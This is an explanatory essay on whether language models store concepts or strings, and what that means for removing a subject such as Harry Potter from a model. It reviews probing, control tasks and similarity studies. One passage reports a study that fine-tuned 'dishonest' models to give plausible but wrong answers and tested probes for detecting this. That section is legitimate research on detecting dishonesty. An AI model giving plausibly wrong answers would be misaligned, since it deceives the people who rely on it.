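# Do language models store concepts or strings? The evidence, and what it means for removing a concept

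## What it would mean to store a concept rather than a string

A large language model is a neural network that takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic training is to predict the next token. Yet these models answer questions about people, places and events that their training texts described in many wordings and languages. Researchers therefore ask whether a model's knowledge is tied to particular words or to their meanings.

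Whether a model stores concepts or strings matters to anyone who wants to remove a subject from a trained model, such as a copyrighted novel or a real person's private details. There may be one place to change if the model stores the subject as a concept, but if it stores only strings of words, there is no such place and the work may never end. The Harry Potter novels are a convenient test case because the name "Harry" often appears with no connection to the books, and readers recognise the character from phrases that leave out his name.

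### From text to hidden states

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. In practice, a program first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model predicts those instead of words. Tokens match English words fairly well, but German words tend to break into smaller pieces. In the textbook's example, the 12 words of a paper title by Einstein become 27 tokens. Many English tokens include the space before the word, and a capital letter can change the token. So "Harry" after a space, "Harry" at the start of a line and "HARRY" can be different tokens or sequences of tokens, and nothing in the vocabulary marks them as the same name.

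For each token the model looks up a vector, the token embedding. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the vocabulary has 50,257 entries and each vector has 1,600 numbers, as nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, describes. A stack of layers then revises the vector at every position. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

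$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the state once attention has made its contribution. Attention heads move information between positions, so the state above "Potter" can come to include the fact that "Harry" stood just before it. The MLP layer processes each position separately and often retrieves facts; given a state that combines the two names, it might add something about Hogwarts. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

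Each layer adds to what it received, so the original token embedding remains a term in the sum at every depth unless a later layer cancels it. The string is therefore present from the start, and the open question is what the layers add to it.

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced, applies that last matrix to a middle layer to show which token the model would output if it stopped there. This gives only a partial view. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that a top-ranked token may play no part in the later computation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often returned just the input token in more than half the layers.

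### Token, lexical item and concept

A lexical item is a word or name that functions as one unit, however many tokens spell it. It sits between the token and the meaning. "Harry Potter" is one lexical item made of at least two tokens. The name can also refer to someone other than the character, since real people share it.

| Text | Token "Harry" | Lexical item "Harry Potter" | Concept of the character |
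|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter boarded the train to Hogwarts | yes | yes | yes |
| Harry Potter, a plumber from Leeds | yes | yes | no |
| Prince Harry | yes | no | no |
| the boy who lived | no | no | yes |
| 哈利·波特 (the name in Chinese) | no | no | yes |

Even the fourth row depends on context. "The boy who lived next door" contains the whole phrase but has nothing to do with the books. The Chinese name shares no token with the English one, so a model cannot carry anything over from one to the other by matching tokens.

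Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. Their example is the word "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. A reader needs the rest of the sentence to know which is meant, but the concept of a financial institution is the same in every sentence where it occurs. They add that a network may have concepts that people have no name for.

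Philosophers have asked for more than this modest definition. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that no agreed standard exists and takes its own from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts must act as mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, combine into thoughts, often be learned, and be shareable between people. Whether anything in a language model applies to the world in Fodor's sense has long been disputed, but the question of removal can be studied without settling that dispute. A developer who wants to remove Harry Potter from a model needs to know whether the model uses one internal state for many phrasings, whatever that state refers to.

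A model trained only to predict tokens could learn such a state from the contexts in which words appear. Jurafsky and Martin point to the distributional hypothesis, an idea from the 1950s that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. A learner who sees both "difficult" and "hard" used to describe steep hills and decisions can infer that they are near-synonyms. "The boy who lived" and "Harry Potter" both appear near "Voldemort" and "Hogwarts". A network that gives the two phrases similar internal states can apply what it learned from one to the other, which improves its predictions. This is a reason to expect models to store concepts, but it is far from enough to show that any given model does.

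### A criterion, and which experiments can test it

An internal state represents a concept if it meets three conditions. It stays the same when the wording, spelling or language changes (invariance). It differs when the meaning changes (contrast). The model also uses it to produce its answer (use).

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, give invariance a formula. Let $x$ be an input that expresses the concept, let $t$ be any change of language, format or medium that preserves the meaning, and let $f$ be the network's encoding. Then

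$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every such } t.$$

A state that never changes would satisfy this, so the criterion also needs contrast. The state for Harry Potter has to change when the text is about the prince or the plumber instead. In practice, the equation cannot hold for a whole hidden state, because the token embedding stays in the sum. It can hold only for part of the state, such as one direction or the output of a few attention heads.

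Philosophers of cognitive science have long insisted that information counts as a representation only if the system uses it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, but if its owner can only use it to mop up spilled milk, that information doesn't help the owner navigate. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, which no driver uses. Much of the information in a language model's hidden state could likewise go unused by the model.

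In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding also requires a representation to carry information and be used by the model, and adds that it must be capable of being wrong. Suppose someone asks a model where Prince Harry went to school, and it answers "Hogwarts". If the model's state for Harry Potter had become active and produced that answer, this would be a misrepresentation in Harding's sense, and fairly good evidence that the state normally affects the model's answers.

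A real model can meet one of these conditions without fully meeting another. Opiełka and colleagues gave two versions of the Llama 3.1 model word pairs that illustrate a relation, such as antonyms, in English, in a second language and as multiple-choice questions. They first selected the attention heads with the largest effect on the answer. In the open-ended questions, the outputs of these heads grouped by relation across languages, but the multiple-choice items clustered together whatever the relation. These heads therefore affected the answer without being fully invariant. A different small set of heads tracked the relation much better, with an average similarity of about 0.8 between languages and 0.7 when the format switched to multiple choice. These heads sometimes encoded the right relation even when the model gave a wrong answer. Invariance is therefore a matter of degree, and showing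 that a model meets one condition does not establish that it meets the others.

Three kinds of experiment bear on the criterion, and none covers it alone.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether a passage concerns Harry Potter. A successful probe shows contrast, but it shows invariance only if the test includes wordings that the training left out. A probe trained on English sentences containing the name may have learned to detect only the token, so researchers need to test it on "the boy who lived", the Chinese name and Prince Harry. No probe result shows that the model uses the information. Yetman explains that researchers usually keep probes small and simple because a very powerful one can extract information that the rest of the model could not. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, since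 another probe might succeed.

A similarity comparison needs no classifier. Researchers record the model's states for many inputs, measure how similar each pair is, and check whether the states group by meaning or by wording. This tests invariance and contrast fairly directly but, like linear probing, doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, classify both methods as showing information in a format the system could use, and stress that such information may still have no effect on behaviour.

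To test whether a model uses a state, researchers must intervene by altering the state and watching the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes interventions as a way to check what probes find. Yetman recounts a clear case involving a model that Li and colleagues trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues found directions in the model's hidden states that encoded who held each square. When they flipped a square from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Researchers can also test invariance by inserting the state from one wording into a run with another. If inserting the state from a Chinese sentence about Harry Potter into an English run makes the model mention Hogwarts, then the two languages share something in the model that affects the answer.

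An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may have two routes to the same answer. Yetman compares this to a grease fire and a lightning strike that set a house alight at the same moment. The house would still burn if only one of them were prevented. A developer who tries to remove a concept by blocking one route may therefore leave the other intact.

### Two opposed predictions about removal

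The n-gram model, which counts how often words follow one another in its training text, is the simplest model for which a pure string view is true. Some critics have described large models in similar terms. In 2021, Bender and colleagues wrote of a system "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Yetman interprets the strong reading of such remarks as saying that the model is a look-up table, a list of inputs with an output stored for each. A table of products up to 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, so a model of this kind should fail on inputs unlike any in its training.

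At least some models can handle cases they were not shown. Li and colleagues retrained the Othello model on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree, and 99.98% of its moves on ordinary games were still legal. Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names, then asked it to name colours from a part of the spectrum that the examples had not covered. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole colour space, which made every pair new but preserved the relations between colours, and the model scored 36%. With random pairings, it scored 13%.

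These results rule out a plain look-up table for those tasks, but they do not yet establish that models store concepts, because a system can generalise over spelling alone. Yetman describes a translator that files words by their letter pairs. Given "kitty", a word it has not encountered, it finds the similar word "kitten" and correctly outputs *chaton*. He reasonably counts the letter-pair files as representations, but they represent surface form. A model built this way might link "Hary Poter" to "Harry Potter", but it would not link "the boy who lived" to that name. A string view worth testing should allow this much generalisation.

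If a model stores strings, a developer has to remove a concept one phrasing at a time. Suppose a developer trains a model until it can no longer complete "Harry Potter's best friends are Ron and". The training affects only that sentence and others that look like it, so the model still gives the old answer when the question is about "the boy who lived" or is asked in Chinese. The developer can never have a full list of phrasings to remove, because people can always describe the character in a new way. Removal can also damage other knowledge, since anything that weakens the associations of the token "Harry" weakens them for Prince Harry too.

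Bau Lab's *Are Concepts Different from Words?*, the opening notes of a university course on the subject, takes the opposite view and describes concepts as the structures that stay stable when language and phrasing change. In the pure form of this view, every phrasing of a concept produces the same internal state, and the facts about the concept depend on that state. A single change to that state removes the facts under every phrasing, including those nobody thought to test. Facts about Prince Harry are unaffected, because sentences about him never produce that state.

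When a developer removes a concept using one set of wordings, the two views make different measurable predictions about how far the removal extends to other wordings and whether it spares text that shares the tokens but not the concept.

A model may store a concept in a form that doesn't depend on wording or language, and still store it several times. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from declining a request, but other structures may encode refusal too. If one change fails to remove Harry Potter, duplication could be the reason, so the failure alone doesn't show that the model stores strings. The pattern of what survives is better evidence. Knowledge that survives in some wordings or languages but not others points to strings, while knowledge that survives evenly across all phrasings looks more like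 a second copy.

Even a model that no longer produces text about Harry Potter in any language may have lost only the ability to express the concept, rather than the concept itself. Bau Lab cites work on DeepSeek models whose internal states encode sensitive topics that the models refuse to discuss.

A model could store both concepts and strings, and most people who have looked at the evidence would probably start from that view. Yetman, who argues for representations, grants that models sometimes retrieve memorised text. A model that copies a word exactly also can't be working from meaning alone. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage in which "plasma" was due to appear a second time, the word became the top guess only in the last few layers, so some record of that particular string had survived up to those layers. If a model keeps a shared concept alongside separate routes for particular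 strings, a removal should extend to some new wordings and miss others, perhaps reaching a close paraphrase but missing a translation. Experiments would have to measure how much it misses, and the answer may differ between a famous character and an obscure one.

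## Probes: what can be read from a model's internal states

The simplest probes are linear. To detect whether a passage is about Harry Potter, a linear probe takes the hidden state $h$ at the passage's last token and computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b).$$

Here $w$ is a list of learned weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by its weight and adds the results and $b$. The function $\sigma$ then turns this sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe is called linear because it combines the numbers in $h$ only through this weighted sum. The weights define a direction in the model's internal space, and the probe measures how far each state lies along it. To predict a quantity such as latitude, researchers drop $\sigma$ and fit a linear regression.

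If the probe does well on passages outside its training set, a weighted sum of the numbers in the state can recover the answer. But the probe may have done most of the learning itself, or the answer may be predictable from the words of the passage without any processing by the model.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure how much of the learning is done by the probe rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same in all sentences, so "Harry" might always be labelled a verb. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy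 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting that hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the probe's selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

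Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes could identify the word more easily from the first layer. Since most words have a usual part of speech, a probe that mostly detects words can appear to detect grammar.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task, where the labels are random, must come from the probe alone. One method in the paper reached 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the hidden states, so a probe scores worse if it needs a lot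 of data or complexity.

A probe can pass a control task and still get most of its accuracy from vocabulary. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for abstract concepts such as ambition on pairs of short texts with matching sentence structure. Accuracy dropped to about 50% when they randomised the training labels, so the probes were not just fitting arbitrary labels. But a probe on the average of the input token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, detected ambition with 87% accuracy, compared with about 92% for the best probes on Llama-3-8B's final-token states. The benefit of processing was clearer in 32-sentence stories, where the probe's output on the final-token states rose and fell as ambition came and went. A running average of all the states so far lost this pattern.

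### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

The probes that did most to suggest that language models represent the world came from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They assembled six datasets of names, including 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, with coordinates or dates for each. They ran every name through the Llama-2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and recorded the hidden state at the name's last token. For each layer they fitted a ridge regression,

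$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2,$$

where each row of $A$ is the state for one name and each row of $Y$ is its true location or date. The term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights, which makes memorising individual names harder.

Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes on unseen names with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the linear probe scored 0.91 on world places, 0.84 on years of death and 0.75 on the dates of news headlines. It scored only 0.36 on New York City locations, many of which are obscure. More complex probes did little better, and scores were generally higher for larger models. They concluded that the models had learned coherent representations of the world rather than a mass of superficial statistics.

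Gurnee and Tegmark also identified a weakness in their own evidence. A model might represent only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could then learn from its training labels where each country lies and place every town at the centre of its country, so the map would be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a measure where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to other places but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned the map itself.

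### The same information in static word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the place and time experiments with static word embeddings instead of a language model. These embeddings give each word a single vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a large corpus, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". He represented a name or a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words, which ignores their order. Anything a probe can extract from this average must already be present in fixed associations between words.

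On Gurnee and Tegmark's data, with the same split into training and test names, these averages gave an $R^2$ of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 and 0.78 in Barenholtz's replication. So word associations alone account for more than half of the score that had supported the claim of a world model.

Some of the remaining gap arises because the same name can refer to different things. Averaging word vectors uses the same vector for "Harry" in "Prince Harry" and "Harry Potter". Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a static vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and the articles connected with it. The table compares the methods on the names that have such a vector.

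| Representation | Places: $R^2$ (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: $R^2$ | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
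| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia, a smaller open model, on $R^2$ for places, and come very close to Llama-2-7B on years of death. The comparison favors the article vectors, because someone has already matched each name to the right place or person, and because the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the names. Llama-2 has to identify each place or person from the name alone, yet its median error on places is less than a third of theirs.

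A predictor can also reach a high $R^2$ without a detailed map. Using the average position of each place's true country as the prediction gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, no method put historical figures in a meaningful order. When Barenholtz held out entire continents, every method did worse than guessing the average. For held-out periods of history, Llama-2 had an $R^2$ of 0.19, while the static vectors scored below zero.

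These predictions often rely on ordinary words. The vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western place names are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can combine many such indirect associations into a rough estimate of longitude.

Barenholtz found the same pattern in work on pain and emotion. Tagliabue and colleagues had reported that 25 language models contain a direction separating descriptions of pain from sentences about fear, sadness or neutral events. Separation is measured by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen description of pain above a randomly chosen comparison sentence, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Static vectors separated pain from the main set of controls with an AUC of 0.85–0.88, against 0.91–1.00 for the language models. They scored only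 0.66–0.71 at separating pain from intense positive experiences, which every language model could do.

Sofroniew and colleagues tried to rule out a verbal shortcut by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories that never named the emotion they described, but the stories could still use other words associated with that emotion. Barenholtz tested static vectors on 709 stories of the same kind from an independent replication, covering twelve emotions. The vectors assigned 41–51% of unseen stories to the right emotion, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. Using only the vector for each emotion's name, with no stories to learn from, still gave 28–33%.

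A passage full of wands, owls and Quidditch would pose the same problem for a Harry Potter probe. The probe could detect the subject without the character's name, but static vectors probably could too. "The boy who lived" is a better test because none of its four words is particularly associated with the novels.

Barenholtz's results don't show that language models lack world models, and he makes no such claim. The largest model he ran had 7 billion parameters, while Gurnee and Tegmark got their strongest results from one with 70 billion. His method also cannot explain experiments in which changing a model's internal state changes its answer. In one such experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activity of a single neuron in Llama-2-7B, and the model changed the decade it predicted for a song, film or book.

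### How co-occurrence produces a map

It may seem odd that counting words could produce a map at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical explanation. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their individual frequencies. Word embedding models learn the main patterns in a table whose entries are approximately

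$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

An entry is positive when two words appear together more often than their frequencies would predict. Karkada and colleagues then assume that, for words on a continuum such as the months, this excess depends only on the distance between them:

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,C(\mathrm{dist}(x_i,x_j)),$$

where $x_i$ is the word's position on the continuum. Once one allows for how common each month is, April and June should appear together about as often as September and November. Counts from Wikipedia fit this assumption well.

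With equally spaced months on a repeating calendar, each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place. The main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves. If $x_i$ runs from −1 to 1 over the year, the month's vector is therefore proportional to

$$(a_1\cos \pi x_i,\; a_1\sin \pi x_i,\; a_2\cos 2\pi x_i,\; a_2\sin 2\pi x_i,\;\dots),$$

with the slowest waves largest. The first two coordinates trace a circle. Historical years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. For places, the corresponding waves vary slowly across the map, and a linear probe can combine them to recover latitude and longitude. Faster waves add finer detail. Karkada and colleagues proved these results for word embeddings and found similar shapes in the internal states of large language models.

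They then deleted every count of two months appearing together. Embeddings built from the altered table still arranged the months in a circle, because other words are also related to the season. "Ski" appears more often with "December", and "beach" with "August". The number words "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, could not restore the circle. The structure therefore depends on a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects a large part of the vocabulary.

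The theory doesn't fully explain how a language model uses context. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb. When a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the model's states for the months become more circular from layer to layer. A fixed vector cannot change with context like this. Karkada and colleagues also did not explain hierarchical categories, which *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) addresses.

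### Whether this structure is conceptual

One answer is that relations between words are enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Piantadosi and Hill's view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen a prime number, and most people know about quarks only from what others have said or written. Harry Potter suits this view especially well because he is fictional. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) offers experimental support from thousands of object concepts, and concludes that predicting language can by itself produce a conceptual structure similar to people's.

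The opposite answer is that relations between words never connect the words to what they are about. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) says that words without a link to concepts are like a foreign language the listener does not know. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) grants that relations could fix the meaning of logical words such as "and", but these words don't refer to anything in the world, so the point doesn't extend easily to "Paris". *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that transformers do more than count pairs of words but still learn from how words are used in text, while people also connect words with physical experience. In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

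For removal, we can set aside the question of reference and ask how well co-occurrence structure meets the criterion of invariance, contrast and use. It has some invariance, since names with no letters in common can have similar vectors. It lacks contrast when a word has several meanings, because static vectors cannot distinguish one "Harry" from another. Language models improve on this. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) found that different models' states resembled one another much more than they resembled Word2Vec or GloVe vectors. Scrambling the context reduced the resemblance between models, especially in deeper layers, so the models share some structure that depends on word order and context.

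The month experiment suggests that even the simpler structure is more than a list of strings. It also suggests that deleting the sentences that name a concept may not remove the concept. If the circular arrangement of the months can be recovered from words like "ski", a model might recover a good deal about Harry Potter from sentences about Hermione and Hogwarts.

### Truth probes and unfamiliar wording

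A map probe needs only associations with a name, but the truth of a statement depends on how its parts are combined. If a model represents facts independently of wording, a probe should tell true statements from false ones however they are phrased. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a linear probe, a small neural network, and a method called P(True), which asks the model whether a statement is true and compares the probabilities of the two answers.

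They altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, by rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and by translating them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed the labels to match. To measure how unfamiliar each version was, they used perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right),$$

which is high when the model assigns low probability to the text's $N$ tokens $u_i$. For models with public training data, perplexity closely tracked how often the statement's word sequences appeared in that data.

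On simple original statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores fell as perplexity rose on all four datasets, but the rate varied widely. With the neural-network probe, Gemma-3 4B's scores barely declined, while those of Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study, declined fastest. Keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test did not help. Translating the statements into French and Spanish lowered the AUC more than expected from their perplexity, which was barely higher than that of the English statements.

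Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset. If they had reused the original probe, it could have failed only because the information had moved to another direction. A new probe can use information anywhere in the state, so a low score is better evidence that true and false statements have become hard to separate. But a high score no longer shows invariance, because each probe may rely on a different direction. For example, the retrained neural-network probe handled negation without loss, although earlier researchers had found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones.

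Probes may also do worse on unfamiliar text because the model has trouble reading it, not because its knowledge is shallow. A typo can split a name into unusual tokens, so that the model fails to recognise who the statement is about. Similarly, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places scored lower when the names were in capitals, and lower still when ten random tokens came before each name. Those tokens presumably don't change what the model knows about the place. The position of the probe may matter too. Haller and colleagues used the final token, which typos, punctuation and word order can change, and Gurnee and Tegmark could date headlines better from a full stop added at the end than from the last word. Translation software can also make mistakes that change whether a statement is true. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are unnatural, and they did not test ordinary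 paraphrases because these are hard to generate reliably. Their results show that wording strongly affects whether a probe can read truth from a model's internal state, but they don't settle whether the stored knowledge is itself tied to wording.

Testing a probe on new kinds of statements without retraining it shows more directly what it detects. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and applied them to negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the AUC was close to 0, so the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. They were probably detecting whether the things mentioned belong together, which adding "not" doesn't change. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on negated statements.

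There is also good evidence that truth probes transfer between very different statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes published by Marks and Tegmark in 2023 and compared them with a classifier given only sequences of words. Both were trained on comparisons between numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. The classifier scored 0.49, about chance, while the probes on 13- and 70-billion-parameter models scored 0.97. The two sets of statements share little vocabulary, so surface wording is a poor explanation for the probes' score. Even so, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes transfer between datasets as an unsolved problem, though training on several varied datasets at once helps.

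*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports the largest failure on paraphrases. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, an "honest" one on correct answers and a "dishonest" one on plausible but wrong answers. A linear probe separated the two versions' hidden states with an AUC of at least 0.9997. On paraphrased questions, the same direction gave an AUC of 0.52–0.59.

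This result is weaker evidence about truth than it seems, because the probe separated two versions of a model rather than true statements from false ones. A probe could also distinguish almost perfectly between two versions that Zolfaghari fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty. The honesty direction also transferred to a different set of questions with an AUC above 0.99 in four of the five models, and it is hard to see why a direction tied to wording would work on new questions but fail on rewordings of the old ones. Zolfaghari notes that the fine-tuning settings for the paraphrase test may have differed from those in the main experiment, which could explain part of the drop.

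Probes for reasoning steps have held up better against wording controls. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) labelled passages in solutions to mathematical problems by the operation they perform, such as recalling a formula or splitting a problem into parts. On Qwen3-8B, hidden-state probes averaged an AUC of 0.937 across eight operations, compared with 0.849 for the best text-only classifier. The probes still reached 0.919 on passages containing words typical of a different operation. The text classifiers were simple word-count models, and static vectors would probably narrow the gap, since in Barenholtz's pain experiment they reached at least 0.85 where keyword counts reached only 0.73. But Jeong and colleagues also found that the same word had different hidden states depending on the operation around it, which a single static vector for that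 word could not produce.

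## Comparing internal states when the words change and the meaning does not

A probe can extract a little information about meaning from a state that mostly reflects something else. To see how much of a state depends on meaning, researchers compare whole states, using texts that share a meaning but not their wording and texts that share wording but not a meaning. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

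$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A single cosine similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline, because any two states in a model may be fairly similar. Suppose a model's states for a sentence about Harry Potter and its Chinese translation have a cosine similarity of 0.8. This suggests that the model represents their shared meaning if unrelated sentences score 0.3, but not if unrelated sentences also score 0.8. Differences in the baseline can make studies with similar methods seem to contradict one another.

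### Translations, sums and pictures

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared matching inputs with randomly chosen ones. They proposed that a language model processes different languages and media in one shared space, much as some neuroscientists think a single brain region combines information from the different senses. Let $h(x)$ be the hidden state at the last token of $x$. If $y$ is a translation of $x$, and $u$ is an unrelated sentence in the same language as $y$, the hypothesis predicts

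$$\cos(h(x),h(y)) > \cos(h(x),h(u)).$$

Wu and colleagues compared models' internal states on 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. The four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, were Llama-2 and Llama-3, which learned mostly from English; Baichuan-2, which learned mostly from Chinese; and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. In all four, translations were more similar than the average non-matching pair at the same layer, most clearly in the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports the same middle-layer peak by counting how many nearest neighbours a sentence and its translation share.

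The shared space can favour one language over another. Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3 as it read 1,000 Chinese passages. After layer 17, its states favoured the English translation of the next word over the Chinese word, and the Chinese word caught up only at layer 31, near the end. Baichuan-2 showed the reverse when it read English. In BLOOM, the top tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, even though translations had similar states. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) proposes that this happens because languages share the most abstract levels of structure but differ in vocabulary and low-level grammar, so a model needs to keep both.

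Arithmetic gave similar results. The state for "5+3" was more similar to the state for "two plus six", which has the same value, than to the states for sums with other values. It was also similar to the state for "five plus three", as expected, since the token embeddings of "5" and "five" are already close. In models that accept images or sound, pictures were closer to their own captions than to other captions, and recordings were closer to their own labels.

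One of these tests, by Wu and colleagues, had a much stricter baseline. They paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation that states who sold what to whom. Shared words alone could make the internal states for the two similar, so they also swapped the two names in the notation, which kept the same words but made the meaning wrong. Across 2,233 sentences, the correct notation was still closer to the sentence on average than the swapped one, although BLOOM did little better than chance.

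Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models use the shared space. They took the difference between Llama-3's states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model continued Spanish or Chinese text. This shifted the output's sentiment about as well as steering with words in the text's own language. They also showed two colours to Chameleon, which reads images, and replaced its states for one with the vector for a third colour's English name. At the best layer, the model named the new colour and the untouched one correctly more than 80% of the time. Sentiment and colour therefore meet the criterion of use as well as invariance, but they are much coarser than the facts about a particular character.

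### A shared word against a shared meaning

A translation only has to be closer than a random sentence to pass most of these tests. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, set a shared meaning directly against a shared word. They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct senses from a collection of sentences that people had labelled by sense, and compared four kinds of pair:

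| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (loans) | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (loans) and "lender" | "bank" (loans) and "window" |

For each sentence they recorded the activity of the neurons in every MLP layer at the last token of the target word. Let $B$ be the average similarity when both word and meaning match, $W$ when only the word matches, $M$ when only the meaning matches, and $N$ when neither does. Their lexical contribution ratio is

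$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{W-M}{B-N}.$$

It is positive when a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning does, and 1 when the word accounts for all of the overlap.

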